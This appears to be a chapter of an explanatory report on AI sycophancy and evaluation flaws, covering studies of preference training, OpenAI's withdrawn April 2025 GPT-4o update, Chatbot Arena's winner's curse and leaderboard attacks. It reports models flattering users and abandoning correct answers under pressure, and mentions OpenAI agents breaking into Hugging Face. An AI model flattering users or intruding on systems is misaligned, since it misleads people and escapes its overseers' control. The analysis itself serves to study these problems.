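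Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that preference training works well when people can judge success immediately, for example by checking whether code runs or whether an explanation is clear. It works badly for relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals, where the result may take weeks to appear and the developer rarely hears about it. Training then relies on how the user felt at the end of the reply. For example, someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a job can report at that point only whether the conversation seemed helpful.

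In Shapira and colleagues' paper, a model agreed with users' mistakes more often overall after preference training than before, even though the reward models they examined favoured corrections on most prompts. They compared only one such pair of models, so this may not be typical. But it suggests that counting the prompts where approval favours corrections isn't enough, because a strong preference for agreement on a minority of prompts can outweigh a weak preference for correction on the rest.

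### Whether the studies measure flattery

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, object that flattery is something people perceive, yet none of the studies they reviewed had measured whether anyone perceived it. The studies used five methods:

- adding a description of the user to the prompt
- asking "Are you sure?"
- putting misleading words in a question
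- pairing an image with a false statement
- having another AI model judge the answers

Tests for sycophancy can also pick up other behaviour. A model that drops a correct answer when a user asks "Are you sure?" may be deferring to the user, or it may be unreliable under any kind of prodding. A model that adapts to a description of the user may be personalising its answer, which many people want. Batzner and colleagues suggest plainer names such as "agreeableness bias" for results that don't involve human judges.

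They are right that the word covers too much. Shapira and colleagues count agreement with factual errors, while Cheng and colleagues count endorsement of people's actions, so their percentages aren't comparable. But the objection barely weakens the worked example, because a model that repeats a medical mistake has given a bad answer whatever we call the behaviour.

Users' perceptions would also be a poor test for the most worrying cases. Participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". According to the preprint, those who talked to it mentioned objectivity about as often as those who talked to the critical one. Users can more easily discount flattery they recognise, so a measure based on their perceptions would tend to miss the flattery that misleads them.

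### Models that stop listening

A developer might respond by penalising agreement. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making the model agree more. In the muscle example, a penalty of 0.405 exactly cancels the raters' bias, so the model still agrees with the user half the time, as it did before training. But the penalty should apply only when the user is wrong, so the developer needs a reliable way to identify false beliefs. If one existed for every subject, there would be much less need to ask raters.

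*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when training doesn't distinguish a model that abandons a correct answer because a user objects from one that abandons a wrong answer because it has been given evidence. Before any extra training, three of the four small open models tested gave up between 50 and 74 per cent of their correct answers under pressure, and the fourth gave up 17 per cent. Given a reference note with good evidence, all four corrected between 54 and 64 per cent of their wrong answers. They corrected fewer when the user presented the same note as a personal opinion.

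The researchers then trained each model to hold on to correct answers under pressure. The training worked on three of the four models, but it made them less responsive to evidence in nine of twelve tests. The worst result came from Llama-3.1-8B on a fact-checking task, where the share of correct answers it abandoned fell by 33 percentage points but the share of wrong answers it corrected fell by 54. The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, had been the most resistant to pressure before the training, but afterwards it gave in more often on all four tasks.

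Training on both skills together did better, improving both in nine of sixteen tests. On a set of questions about obscure people and things, Llama-3.1-8B's rate of abandoning correct answers was 47 points lower, and its rate of correcting wrong ones was at least 13 points higher. The conflict therefore isn't inevitable, but Ma and colleagues found that many of the same internal components drive both behaviours, which may explain why changing one without the other is hard. The models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may separate the two behaviours more easily.

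## The ChatGPT update that users liked in testing and OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users too much. The update had done well in an A/B test, which makes it the closest documented parallel in AI to a film that tests well but fails on release.

Most of what is known comes from a detailed explanation that OpenAI published on 2 May and a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

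### The winning version and the doubts about it

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many versions of the update, each using a slightly different method to improve its ability in science and coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition. OpenAI kept a handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, then tried those on some users. A version that staff called HH clearly won. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

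In its own account, OpenAI doesn't mention the other candidates or the return visits. It confirms that the people who tried the update seemed to like it, and it lists "usage patterns" among the things A/B tests measure.

OpenAI had been counting return visits for about two years. In early 2023 it hired an audience measurement company, which it later bought, to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told The New York Times that the tracking was controversial at the time. Staff had cared about whether demonstrations impressed people, and some asked why it mattered if anyone used the product.

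The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH before the release. A member told the reporters that the team had said HH felt off because it did too much to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI describes a weaker warning. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly" off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style. The two accounts could both be true if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but left the word out of its formal feedback. OpenAI's decision is harder to excuse if it overrode a correct diagnosis rather than a vague unease.

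Either way, the experts had no score to support them, because OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. The company did have a rule against it. According to Fortune, the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, says the assistant exists to help the user, "not flatter them". A test was also feasible, since the rival developer Anthropic had built one in 2022.

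OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update and now describes this as "the wrong call". In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) finds the decision understandable because AI researchers are trained to raise measurable scores. A review like OpenAI's involves something like hundreds of these scores, so it is easy to believe that they cover everything.

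One correct warning doesn't show that experts should generally overrule the scores. If the testers felt uneasy about most updates, their unease would be weak evidence of a problem with any one of them. In *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, Jessica doubts that people's judgements of a model's personality are stable, since their ideas of what is appropriate shift as they learn what the models can do. OpenAI could check its experts' judgement by recording their predictions before each release and comparing them with later complaints.

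### Four days in April

OpenAI started releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Some users complained right away that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

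By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The restored version, called GG, dated from late March. OpenAI described its responses as "more balanced". But Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that GG was one of those. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

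A film fails when too few people buy tickets, and HH may not have failed in that sense. Neither account says that people used ChatGPT less during those four days. The complaints came from the most vocal users, and the rest may have liked HH as much as the test group did. Lambert wonders whether it was a better assistant for most purposes and useless only for personal reflection and debate. If so, the A/B test correctly predicted the typical user's reaction but didn't measure whether the praise was deserved.

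People's reactions may also have changed, as compliments that are pleasant at first may become grating after a few days. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

Another possible reason is that few people had HH during the test, and they had little occasion to compare experiences. After the release, anyone on social media could see that ChatGPT was flattering everybody. Testing people separately is usually an advantage, but here it may have hidden the problem.

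### How the thumbs changed the model

OpenAI's primary reward signal had been "holding sycophancy in check". The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, brought in fresher data, and changed how the model used memory. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened the primary signal's influence, and that the user ratings probably made the shift towards sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

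Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the formula for preference training shows how such changes can do damage together. Suppose the combined reward for an accurate answer is 0.4 points higher than for a flattering one. With strong optimisation (β = 0.1), a model that initially gave both answers equally often would flatter in about 2 per cent of its answers. If three changes each reduced the difference in reward by 0.15, any one of them would raise flattery to about 8 per cent, which testers could easily miss. All three together would make the reward slightly higher for the flattering answer and raise flattery to 62 per cent.

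These numbers are invented. OpenAI did test the combined model as well as the separate changes, but none of its tests measured flattery, so even a large increase could go undetected.

The employees who spoke to The New York Times explained it more simply, saying that OpenAI had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. A Wall Street Journal article reproduced in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) traces the reliance on users' preferences back to the original GPT-4o of May 2024. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT asked people to choose between two responses, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Early versions trained heavily on these choices barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LMArena, the voting site where Meta's experimental Llama 4 later scored well.

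One person who worked on the model said it produced a "wow" bump in daily users. OpenAI's engineers kept using the same kind of training for later updates, although some staff had warned that too much of it could make the model unsafe. OpenAI therefore added the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to a system that already relied heavily on users' preferences.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are also an odd sample of users' opinions. Lambert understands why a frustrated person clicks thumbs down, and OpenAI agrees that a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. But Lambert has long wondered who regularly clicks thumbs up.

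### HH compared with a test screening

| | Test screening | A/B test of HH |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | About 300 recruits who might buy a ticket | A small number of ChatGPT users |
| What they judge | One whole film | Replies to their own questions |
| What counts | Overall rating and willingness to recommend | Preferred answers and daily return visits |
| Who explains the score | The viewers, in written comments and a focus group | Nobody, though expert testers gave their own impressions |
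| Who can overrule it | The studio, and sometimes the director | OpenAI's management |

The biggest difference (fourth row) is that a studio can read 300 questionnaires to find out why a film got a surprising score, while a record of clicks and return visits doesn't include users' reasons. OpenAI could have asked some of the test users whether the model's praise seemed sincere. That might have exposed HH's flattery, which was crude enough for people to mock, but it would work less well for subtler flattery, which participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues often mistook for objectivity.

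Expert testers at OpenAI were much like a director who dislikes a re-cut that audiences prefer. They were responsible for the character of the product, but somebody else had the final say. Frank Oz lost the argument over *Little Shop of Horrors*, but audiences enjoyed the happy ending more, and enjoyment was a large part of what the studio was selling. OpenAI had promised its users something besides enjoyment, so a high score from users was a weaker reason to release the update.

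### Selecting for return visits

Lambert disagrees with the many people in AI who suspected that OpenAI had made ChatGPT flattering on purpose to keep people using it. Lambert talked to leading people who train models' behaviour at several companies and reports that user retention "isn't remotely on their radar".

Even if that is right, a company can end up with a model that is good at bringing people back. Engineers change a model for many reasons, and some versions will happen to flatter more, end more replies with a question or admit ignorance less often. If those habits bring people back, and the company releases whichever version has the most return visits, the habits will build up over time, even if nobody at the company knows why those versions do better.

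Suppose each update has two candidates that differ by chance in helpfulness and flattery, and that both qualities are equally effective at bringing people back. Choosing the candidate with more return visits raises both helpfulness and flattery by an average of 0.4 standard deviations per update, where a standard deviation is the typical amount by which candidates vary. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. Five rounds of this selection would make the model two standard deviations more flattering.

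Choosing between two versions puts weak pressure on a model compared with training, because the choice gives the company a single yes or no, while preference training can use millions of judgements. Users' reactions helped to train HH and then to select it.

OpenAI says in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people did what they came to do. It still tracks whether they come back each day, week or month, because it takes a return visit as a sign that they found ChatGPT useful.

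Return visits are some evidence that a model is useful, because people abandon tools that give them bad answers, and coming back takes more commitment than clicking a thumb icon. But a flattering model can also bring people back. HH did so in its A/B test, and participants in the live chats run by Cheng and colleagues said they were more likely to return to the sycophantic chatbot. OpenAI also says that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked. Similarly, someone whose problem is solved on Monday may have no reason to return on Tuesday, so a daily return rate could count a success as a failure.

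Return visits would be safer to use as one requirement among several. A developer could make it a rule to release the version that brings back the most people only if separate tests show that it is no less accurate and no more flattering than the current one.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's first list of remedies included giving more weight to long-term satisfaction and letting more users test models before release. More testers wouldn't have stopped HH, because the people who tried it liked it. The second list addressed the problem better, by adding tests for sycophancy and allowing OpenAI to block a release over bad behaviour. OpenAI also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It hadn't announced HH in advance because it expected the change to be minor.

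The first published sycophancy scores came with GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. (OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then brought it back for paying subscribers after complaints, according to the Journal article in Low. Fortune (2026) reported that the company would retire the model in February 2026.) OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for that release, explains that the company graded replies for sycophancy, with lower scores being better, and used the grade as a reward in training.

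| Test | Latest GPT-4o | Main GPT-5 model | GPT-5 reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy on a fixed set of messages | 0.145 | 0.052 | 0.040 |
| Sycophantic replies in early A/B tests, free users | baseline | 69% fewer | not given |
| Sycophantic replies in early A/B tests, paid users | baseline | 75% fewer | not given |

In April, OpenAI had used an A/B test to find out whether people liked the model. This time, it also counted how many replies in a random sample were sycophantic, a measurement it had lacked for HH.

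The improvement is probably real, but its size is hard to interpret. OpenAI doesn't say how common sycophantic replies were before, so a 69 per cent fall could be from 10 per cent of replies to about 3 per cent, or from 1 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. Goodhart's law is also a concern, because OpenAI trained GPT-5 to get a good sycophancy grade. If the tests used a similar grader, the model may partly have learned to avoid the kinds of flattery the grader recognises.

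OpenAI has since published less about sycophancy. Its *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (March 2026) and the safety chapter of its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) give no score for it. Both report tests of emotional reliance on the chatbot instead, which is a related problem, but a model can praise a hopeless business plan without making the user emotionally reliant on the model. The contents page of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (August 2026), which covers ChatGPT's next default models, lists no section on sycophancy either.

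OpenAI apparently still measures sycophancy. Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* quotes an OpenAI research lead as saying that a new version of the model, released four weeks after the first, was less sycophantic. The announcement gave no figure, so outsiders had to take the improvement on trust.

Good results with users can still outweigh a warning from another test. In deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9 per cent of messages from the August model GPT-5.6 Sol broke OpenAI's safety policies, up from 3.3 per cent for its predecessor. OpenAI released the model after seeing no increase in bad responses during online experiments, and promised to investigate the discrepancy. This is a better reason than it had for releasing HH, because it was looking for bad responses rather than satisfied users, but a limited trial can easily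 miss a rare failure.

The commercial pressure has continued. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer GPT-5 wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to The New York Times. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. That December, according to the Wall Street Journal article in Low, Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and said it should be at the top of LMArena.

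OpenAI told the Journal that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence. That could be true even if the company now uses more feedback, provided the other training signals are strong enough to offset it. Outsiders can't check because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much weight each signal gets.

By September 2026, OpenAI required Astra-based models to pass alignment evaluations before staff could use them widely as coding agents, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI introduced this requirement after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The alignment tests described in the card mostly check whether a model respects restrictions and reports its work honestly. The safety overview at the start of the card doesn't mention sycophancy.

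## What happens when many versions are tested and the best score is kept

OpenAI chose HH because it had the best results among a handful of candidates. Choosing the top scorer is usually sensible, but its score probably overstates its quality, because the top score is usually due partly to luck. This effect is called the winner's curse, and it gets worse as studios and developers test more versions.

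### Seven equally good trailers

Suppose a studio has seven trailers for one film, as Swayable's client did, and shows each to a different group of 200 people. Suppose the trailers are equally good, and half the public would want to see the film after watching any of them. Few groups will split exactly in half. The typical sampling error, called the standard error, is √(0.5 × 0.5/200), or about 3.5 percentage points, so some trailers will score about 47 per cent and others about 53. The highest of the seven scores will average 54.8, which overstates that trailer's appeal by 4.8 points. If the studio shows that trailer to 200 new people, it will score 50 on average.

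When the versions are equally good, the expected excess depends only on how many there are and on the standard error.

| Equally good versions | Expected excess, in standard errors | Excess with 200 viewers each, points | Excess with 1,000 viewers each, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 1.35 | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 7.1 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 8.0 | 3.6 |

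Picking the winner does no harm when the trailers are equally appealing, and it is the best bet when they differ. If their true appeal varies by about as much as the sampling error, the winner of seven will score 6.8 points above the average trailer. Half of that lead will reflect greater appeal, and the rest will be sampling error. The studio can therefore trust the choice more than the score. The score can mislead people who use it for another purpose, such as forecasting ticket sales or comparing the film with a rival that tested only one trailer.

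### Bad scores that improve on their own

Luck also affects the bottom of the ranking. A film with a very low score has probably been unlucky as well as bad, so it will tend to score higher in its next test even if nobody changes it. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Suppose films' true scores average 65 with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a screening for 300 viewers who influence one another slightly has a standard error of 5.7 points. A film that scores 45 will score about 50 on average at its next screening, even if nobody changes it. If the studio has spent a month re-cutting the film, everyone involved will be inclined to credit the new cut for those five points.

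Studios re-cut films largely because they have scored badly, so a research firm would see scores rise after its advice even if the advice were worthless. A five-point rise of this kind can't explain the 25-point rise for *Fatal Attraction*, but it could easily explain the rise for *The War of the Roses*, whose score "came up" by an unstated amount. A studio can check for this effect by screening the old cut again. Frank Oz did this with *Little Shop of Horrors*, and the score barely rose, so the first audience hadn't been unusually hostile.

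### Twenty-seven versions of one model

The best-documented case in AI concerns Chatbot Arena, the voting site where an unreleased version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second. The site's operator, then called LMArena and now Arena, turns votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, which also links answers' scores to raters' choices in preference training. Each model gets one score, and the operator chooses the scores that best fit all the votes. Beating a strong opponent therefore counts for more than beating a weak one, and models that have never been paired can be compared through opponents they share. For evenly matched models, the standard error is about 347/√*n* points after *n* votes, or 6.3 points after 3,000.

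Developers can also enter unreleased models under code names. Singh, Nan and colleagues counted these models in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) by collecting 5,864 contests between January and March 2025 and asking the anonymous models who had made them. They traced 27 private models to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon, but none to academic laboratories. Models sometimes misstate their origin, so the counts are approximate. Meta was also about to launch Llama 4, so the counts may make it look more unusual than it was.

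Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they disclosed this. They used Cohere's models for two experiments. In one, they entered the same model twice under different names. In the other, they entered two variants that had both been serious candidates for release. The margins in the table are calculated from their published confidence intervals.

| Models entered | Scores | Difference | Margin of error on the difference | Models ranked between them |
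|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B | 1052 and 1069 | 17 | about 30 | 4 |
| Two variants of Aya-Vision-32B | 1059 and 1097 | 38 | about 34 | 9 |

The first difference is pure luck, and the second is probably partly real. A developer allowed to keep the better score and withdraw the other would have gained several places in both cases.

Singh and colleagues also simulated larger numbers of entries and found that the best of 20 differing variants would score about 50 points above the average one. (A summary box in the paper says 100 points for 10 variants, which doesn't match the main text or the appendix.)

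If 50 identical variants get 3,000 votes each, the best can be expected to score 14.3 points above the average by luck alone. The paper's formula gives 17.7 because it is an approximation that runs high. If the variants' true scores also typically differ by 20 points, the best of 50 will score about 47 points above the average. Only about 4 of those points are luck, and the other 43 reflect voters' real preference for that variant.

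### The operator's reply

Arena rejected much of this, pointing out that the identical models' confidence intervals overlapped, so their scores were consistent with each other. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because the winner's curse comes from differences within the margin of error. Keeping the 1069 and discarding the 1052 raises the reported score through noise alone.

Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that in 2025 it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. This is a good answer to the charge that Cohere was shut out, though it is less convincing on whether everyone knew the rules. LMSYS (2024), the research group that started the site, had published a procedure for testing an unreleased model, under which the developer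 received the result privately and could withdraw the model. But Arena promised in its reply that a future policy would "explicitly state" that developers may test several variants, which suggests that the existing policy didn't.

Arena also argued that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases, so companies can't simply report their highest score. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, was disappointed by this answer because it doesn't address the main problem, which is that a company can look at its private scores and then release the model that scored highest. Willison wanted a footnote beside each top model giving the number of variants its maker had tried and what the others had scored.

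The operator's best argument is that a released model keeps collecting votes from new users, which reduces the effect of luck on its score. In the operator's simulation, 50 tests with 3,000 votes each inflate the winner's score by only about 11 points, close to the exact figure of 14.3, so the two sides hardly disagree about luck. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, the operator adds that differences between variants' true scores are not a bias, since a benchmark is supposed to help developers find their best model.

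The excess from luck shrinks slowly, though. With 27 equal variants and 3,000 votes each, the winner starts about 13 points too high. If the site pools old and new votes, 2,000 new votes will reduce the excess only to about 8 points, and reducing it to 1 point will take about 35,000. A 13-point lead means winning only about 52 per cent of contests, but it can still affect a model's rank. The identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B were only 17 points apart and had four models between them.

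The lasting advantage comes from real differences between the variants, so more votes won't remove it. A company that enters 27 variants can find one that suits the site's voters unusually well, while an equally capable company that enters only one has no others to choose from. The first company has earned its place if people read the ranking as a list of what voters like, but the ranking may mislead people who read it as a list of the most capable models.

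### The site's rules in 2026

As of October 2026, the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still let developers test multiple variants before release, "subject to our system's constraints", and Arena still gives them the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked for a public limit, such as three variants at a time, and for permanent publication of every score, but the rules include neither.

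Since September 2025, Arena has labeled a model's score "preliminary" if the model was tested anonymously before release, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The label stays until the model has "enough fresh votes". This covers more models than the original plan, which applied only to companies that had tested more than ten models in parallel. But the plan required 2,000 new votes, while the current rules don't specify a number. A model can enter the ranking after as few as 1,000 votes, at which point the score of the best of 27 equally good variants would be about 22 points too high.

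Arena also shows a "rank spread" beside each model, the range of ranks it could hold given all the models' confidence intervals. This should discourage readers from taking small differences seriously, but it can't correct for variants that the public never sees.

### A fresh audience for the winner

The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on new people and report only the second score. In the trailer example, that score will be 50 on average, which is correct. The studio must accept the second score, because if it dislikes the result and tries the runner-up, it is choosing among scores again.

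A developer with a fixed set of test questions can do the same by splitting it, using one part to pick the winner and the other, called a held-out sample, to score it. Splitting makes each score less precise. For example, dividing 200 viewers into two groups of 100 raises the standard error of each score from 3.5 to 5 points.

This precaution matters even if the AI model never learns from the test questions. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) describes a researcher who tries several prompts on the same labelled texts and reports the best result. The winning prompt's score is too high, even though no training takes place.

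In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured the winner's curse on 14 AI benchmarks by repeatedly splitting each benchmark's tasks in half, ranking the models on one half and scoring them on the other. The winner's first score was off by an average of 2.38 points. They also devised a correction that needs no new data. They drew many random subsets of the tasks, found the winner on each, and measured how far that winner's score on the subset exceeded its score on the full set. When they scaled this correction for the size of the subsets, it cut the average error to 0.73 points.

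The correction lowered the top scores on the full benchmarks by between 0.09 and 3.86 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, two models shared the lead with 79.2 per cent, and the correction lowered that score by 0.9 points. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Some of the seven may still have been real improvements, because the old record was probably inflated too, but they are weak evidence by themselves. Xu and colleagues also found that luck tends to lower scores near the bottom, which is the pattern behind regression to the mean.

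The correction works only if the researcher can see every model that was tested. If a developer tries 27 versions and publishes one, nobody outside the company can calculate how much of its score was luck. This is a strong argument for Willison's footnote.

### Using the same test again and again

If a developer checks the score on a held-out sample, changes the model and checks again, the sample has started to guide the work and is no longer an independent test. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) describes small AI models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. Each round produced four versions, which were scored on the same questions every time. On another 600 questions that played no part in the choice, the share of each apparent gain that proved real was about what sampling error would predict.

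Someone who wants to cheat can inflate a score much further. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on machine-learning competitions, where participants submit answers to hidden questions and see their score. The attacker submits lists of random yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score above 50 per cent, and combines them by majority vote on each question. With 4,000 questions and 400 random lists, the combined list would score about 57 per cent. It would still score only about 50 per cent on any other questions, because the attacker knows nothing about the subject.

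*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) showed that a test stays reliable through much more reuse if it reveals less. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), by the same group, described a method called Thresholdout, which compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the two are close, the developer sees only the training score and learns almost nothing about the held-out sample. If they are far apart, the developer sees the held-out score with random noise added. Each noisy score uses up part of a budget, and when the budget runs out, Thresholdout stops answering.

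Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, is simpler. It shows a participant a new score only if that score beats their previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it shows the previous best again. With a margin of 2 points on a scale of 0 to 100, the displayed score can rise at most about 50 times, however many entries the participant submits, so they can't learn much from small fluctuations.

The table compares the largest errors these methods allow when participants make *k* submissions to a test with *n* questions. The formulas leave out constant factors, so they show how the errors grow but not their exact size.

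| Method | Largest error | Growth in error from 100 to 10,000 submissions | Questions needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary leaderboard, under attack | √(*k*/*n*) | 10 times | 4 times as many |
| Dwork and colleagues' 2014 method, in its practical form | *k*^(1/5) × (log *k*)^(3/5) / *n*^(2/5) | 3.8 times | 5.7 times as many |
| The Ladder | (log *k*/*n*)^(1/3) | 1.3 times | 8 times as many |

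The Ladder handles many submissions best, but it needs the most extra questions to become more precise. Blum and Hardt proved that no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log *k*/*n*), so a better method may be possible. The Ladder's error is low partly because its task is easier, since it tracks only the best score so far and gives no estimate for entries that fail to beat it.

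All these protections have limits. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of questions the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad ideas the reusable method can handle grows only with the square of the held-out sample's size.

Honest participants may not need much protection. When Blum and Hardt reran a real competition with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard, which had suffered little from reuse. They suggest that participants who only check whether a new entry clearly beats their previous best are, in effect, already following the Ladder's rule.

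### New viewers chosen by the old rules

Film studios mostly avoid the problem of reuse by recruiting new viewers for every screening. A new audience would share the lucky quirks of the last one only by coincidence. But the research firm uses the same specification letter and the same kind of list of twelve films, so it finds the same kind of people. If those people are easier to please than the public, the second score will be too high for the same reason as the first.

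New votes on Chatbot Arena have a similar weakness. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3 per cent of the prompts Cohere's models received through the site in December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January. They also trained three versions of a model with different amounts of data from the site. The version trained on the most Arena data beat a rival model in 49.9 per cent of contests on a set of Arena prompts, compared with 23.5 per cent for the version trained on none, but it did slightly worse on a general knowledge test. Arena objected that those contests were decided by an AI judge rather than human voters. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much such training would raise a model's score on the site, but it suggests that a model can get better at the site's usual questions without improving in general.

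Luck probably had little to do with HH's win. If OpenAI had tested five equally good versions on 100,000 users each, luck would have raised the winner's approval rate by less than 0.2 percentage points. A second group of users chosen the same way would almost certainly have liked HH too.

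## How a test audience can come to favour the product it is testing

Repeating a test with new testers corrects for luck, but not for a bias in how the company chooses them. A product can end up with an unusually friendly audience even if nobody cheats. The company may recruit likely fans, people who dislike the product may leave, regular use may change what those who stay want, and AI models may replace human testers.

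### Recruiting likely fans

If a research firm admits only people who enjoyed three films from a list of twelve, its screening measures a film's appeal to likely fans. Suppose a fifth of the public likes this kind of film, and 80 per cent of them would recommend this one, compared with 30 per cent of everyone else. A screening for fans will score about 80 per cent, while the figure for the whole public is 40 per cent. The higher figure is more useful for selling tickets, since the other four-fifths of the public would rarely buy one, but it doesn't show how to win those people over.

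Kevin Goetz told Maytum that the industry should group people by what they watch, listen to, attend and read rather than by race or gender. Grouping them this way would probably identify ticket buyers better, and it would also make each test audience more uniform in taste.

Selecting a test audience by taste is riskier for a chatbot, because its default version has to serve people of all tastes. An experiment by Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, shows how much this selection can matter. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. About two-thirds chose the AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each person a partner for a five-minute text chat, regardless of their answer.

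Among the 944 people in the analysis, those who wanted the AI and got it rated the conversation better than people with human partners did. Those who wanted a human but got the AI were somewhat more satisfied than people with human partners, but they didn't rate its empathy or their own enjoyment significantly higher. An AI judge rated the chatbot equally empathetic to both groups that talked to it. A test that recruited only volunteers for AI support would therefore have shown a much clearer advantage for the chatbot. The human partners were strangers, though, so the result may not apply to friends or therapists.

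A company can also skew its audience without any entry rule, because frequent users are more likely to visit during a short test. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing*, imagine a website with 100 people who visit every day and 100 who visit on half of all days. A one-day test would include all of the first group and about 50 of the second, so heavy users would make up two-thirds of the sample. A longer test helps, but if many people visit very rarely, doubling its length only halves the bias. In a simulated two-week test, the bias exaggerated a new feature's benefit by about 7 per cent.

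The choice of raters may also affect how much a test rewards flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), used an AI grader to measure how agreeable people's preferred answers were. In one comparison, users had made moral or personal claims that the grader considered invalid. On Chatbot Arena, people preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 23 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries, they preferred the less agreeable answer more often, by 2 points. The two datasets also differ in their questions and instructions, so the raters may explain only part of the difference.

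A company could measure the effect of its recruiting by testing a random sample of the public alongside its usual audience and reporting both scores. A studio could seat 50 people its entry rule would normally exclude. An AI developer could draw testers from everyone who used its chatbot in the past year, including people who rarely use it.

### Losing the people who dislike the product

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, half of whom like agreeable answers and half of whom prefer blunt ones. The chatbot is agreeable, so 90 per cent of the first group and 70 per cent of the second stay each quarter. The last column shows what happens if the company replaces everyone who leaves with new users, split evenly between the two groups.

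| Time | Original users left | Share who like agreeable answers | Share if new users replace those who leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 months | 800 | 56% | 55% |
| 6 months | 650 | 62% | 59% |
| 9 months | 536 | 68% | 62% |
| 12 months | 448 | 73% | 65% |

If everyone votes for the style they like, an agreeable version will tie with a blunt one at the start and beat it by 73 to 27 after a year, although nobody has changed their mind. New users slow the shift but don't stop it, and in the long run the agreeable version's share of the vote approaches 75 per cent.

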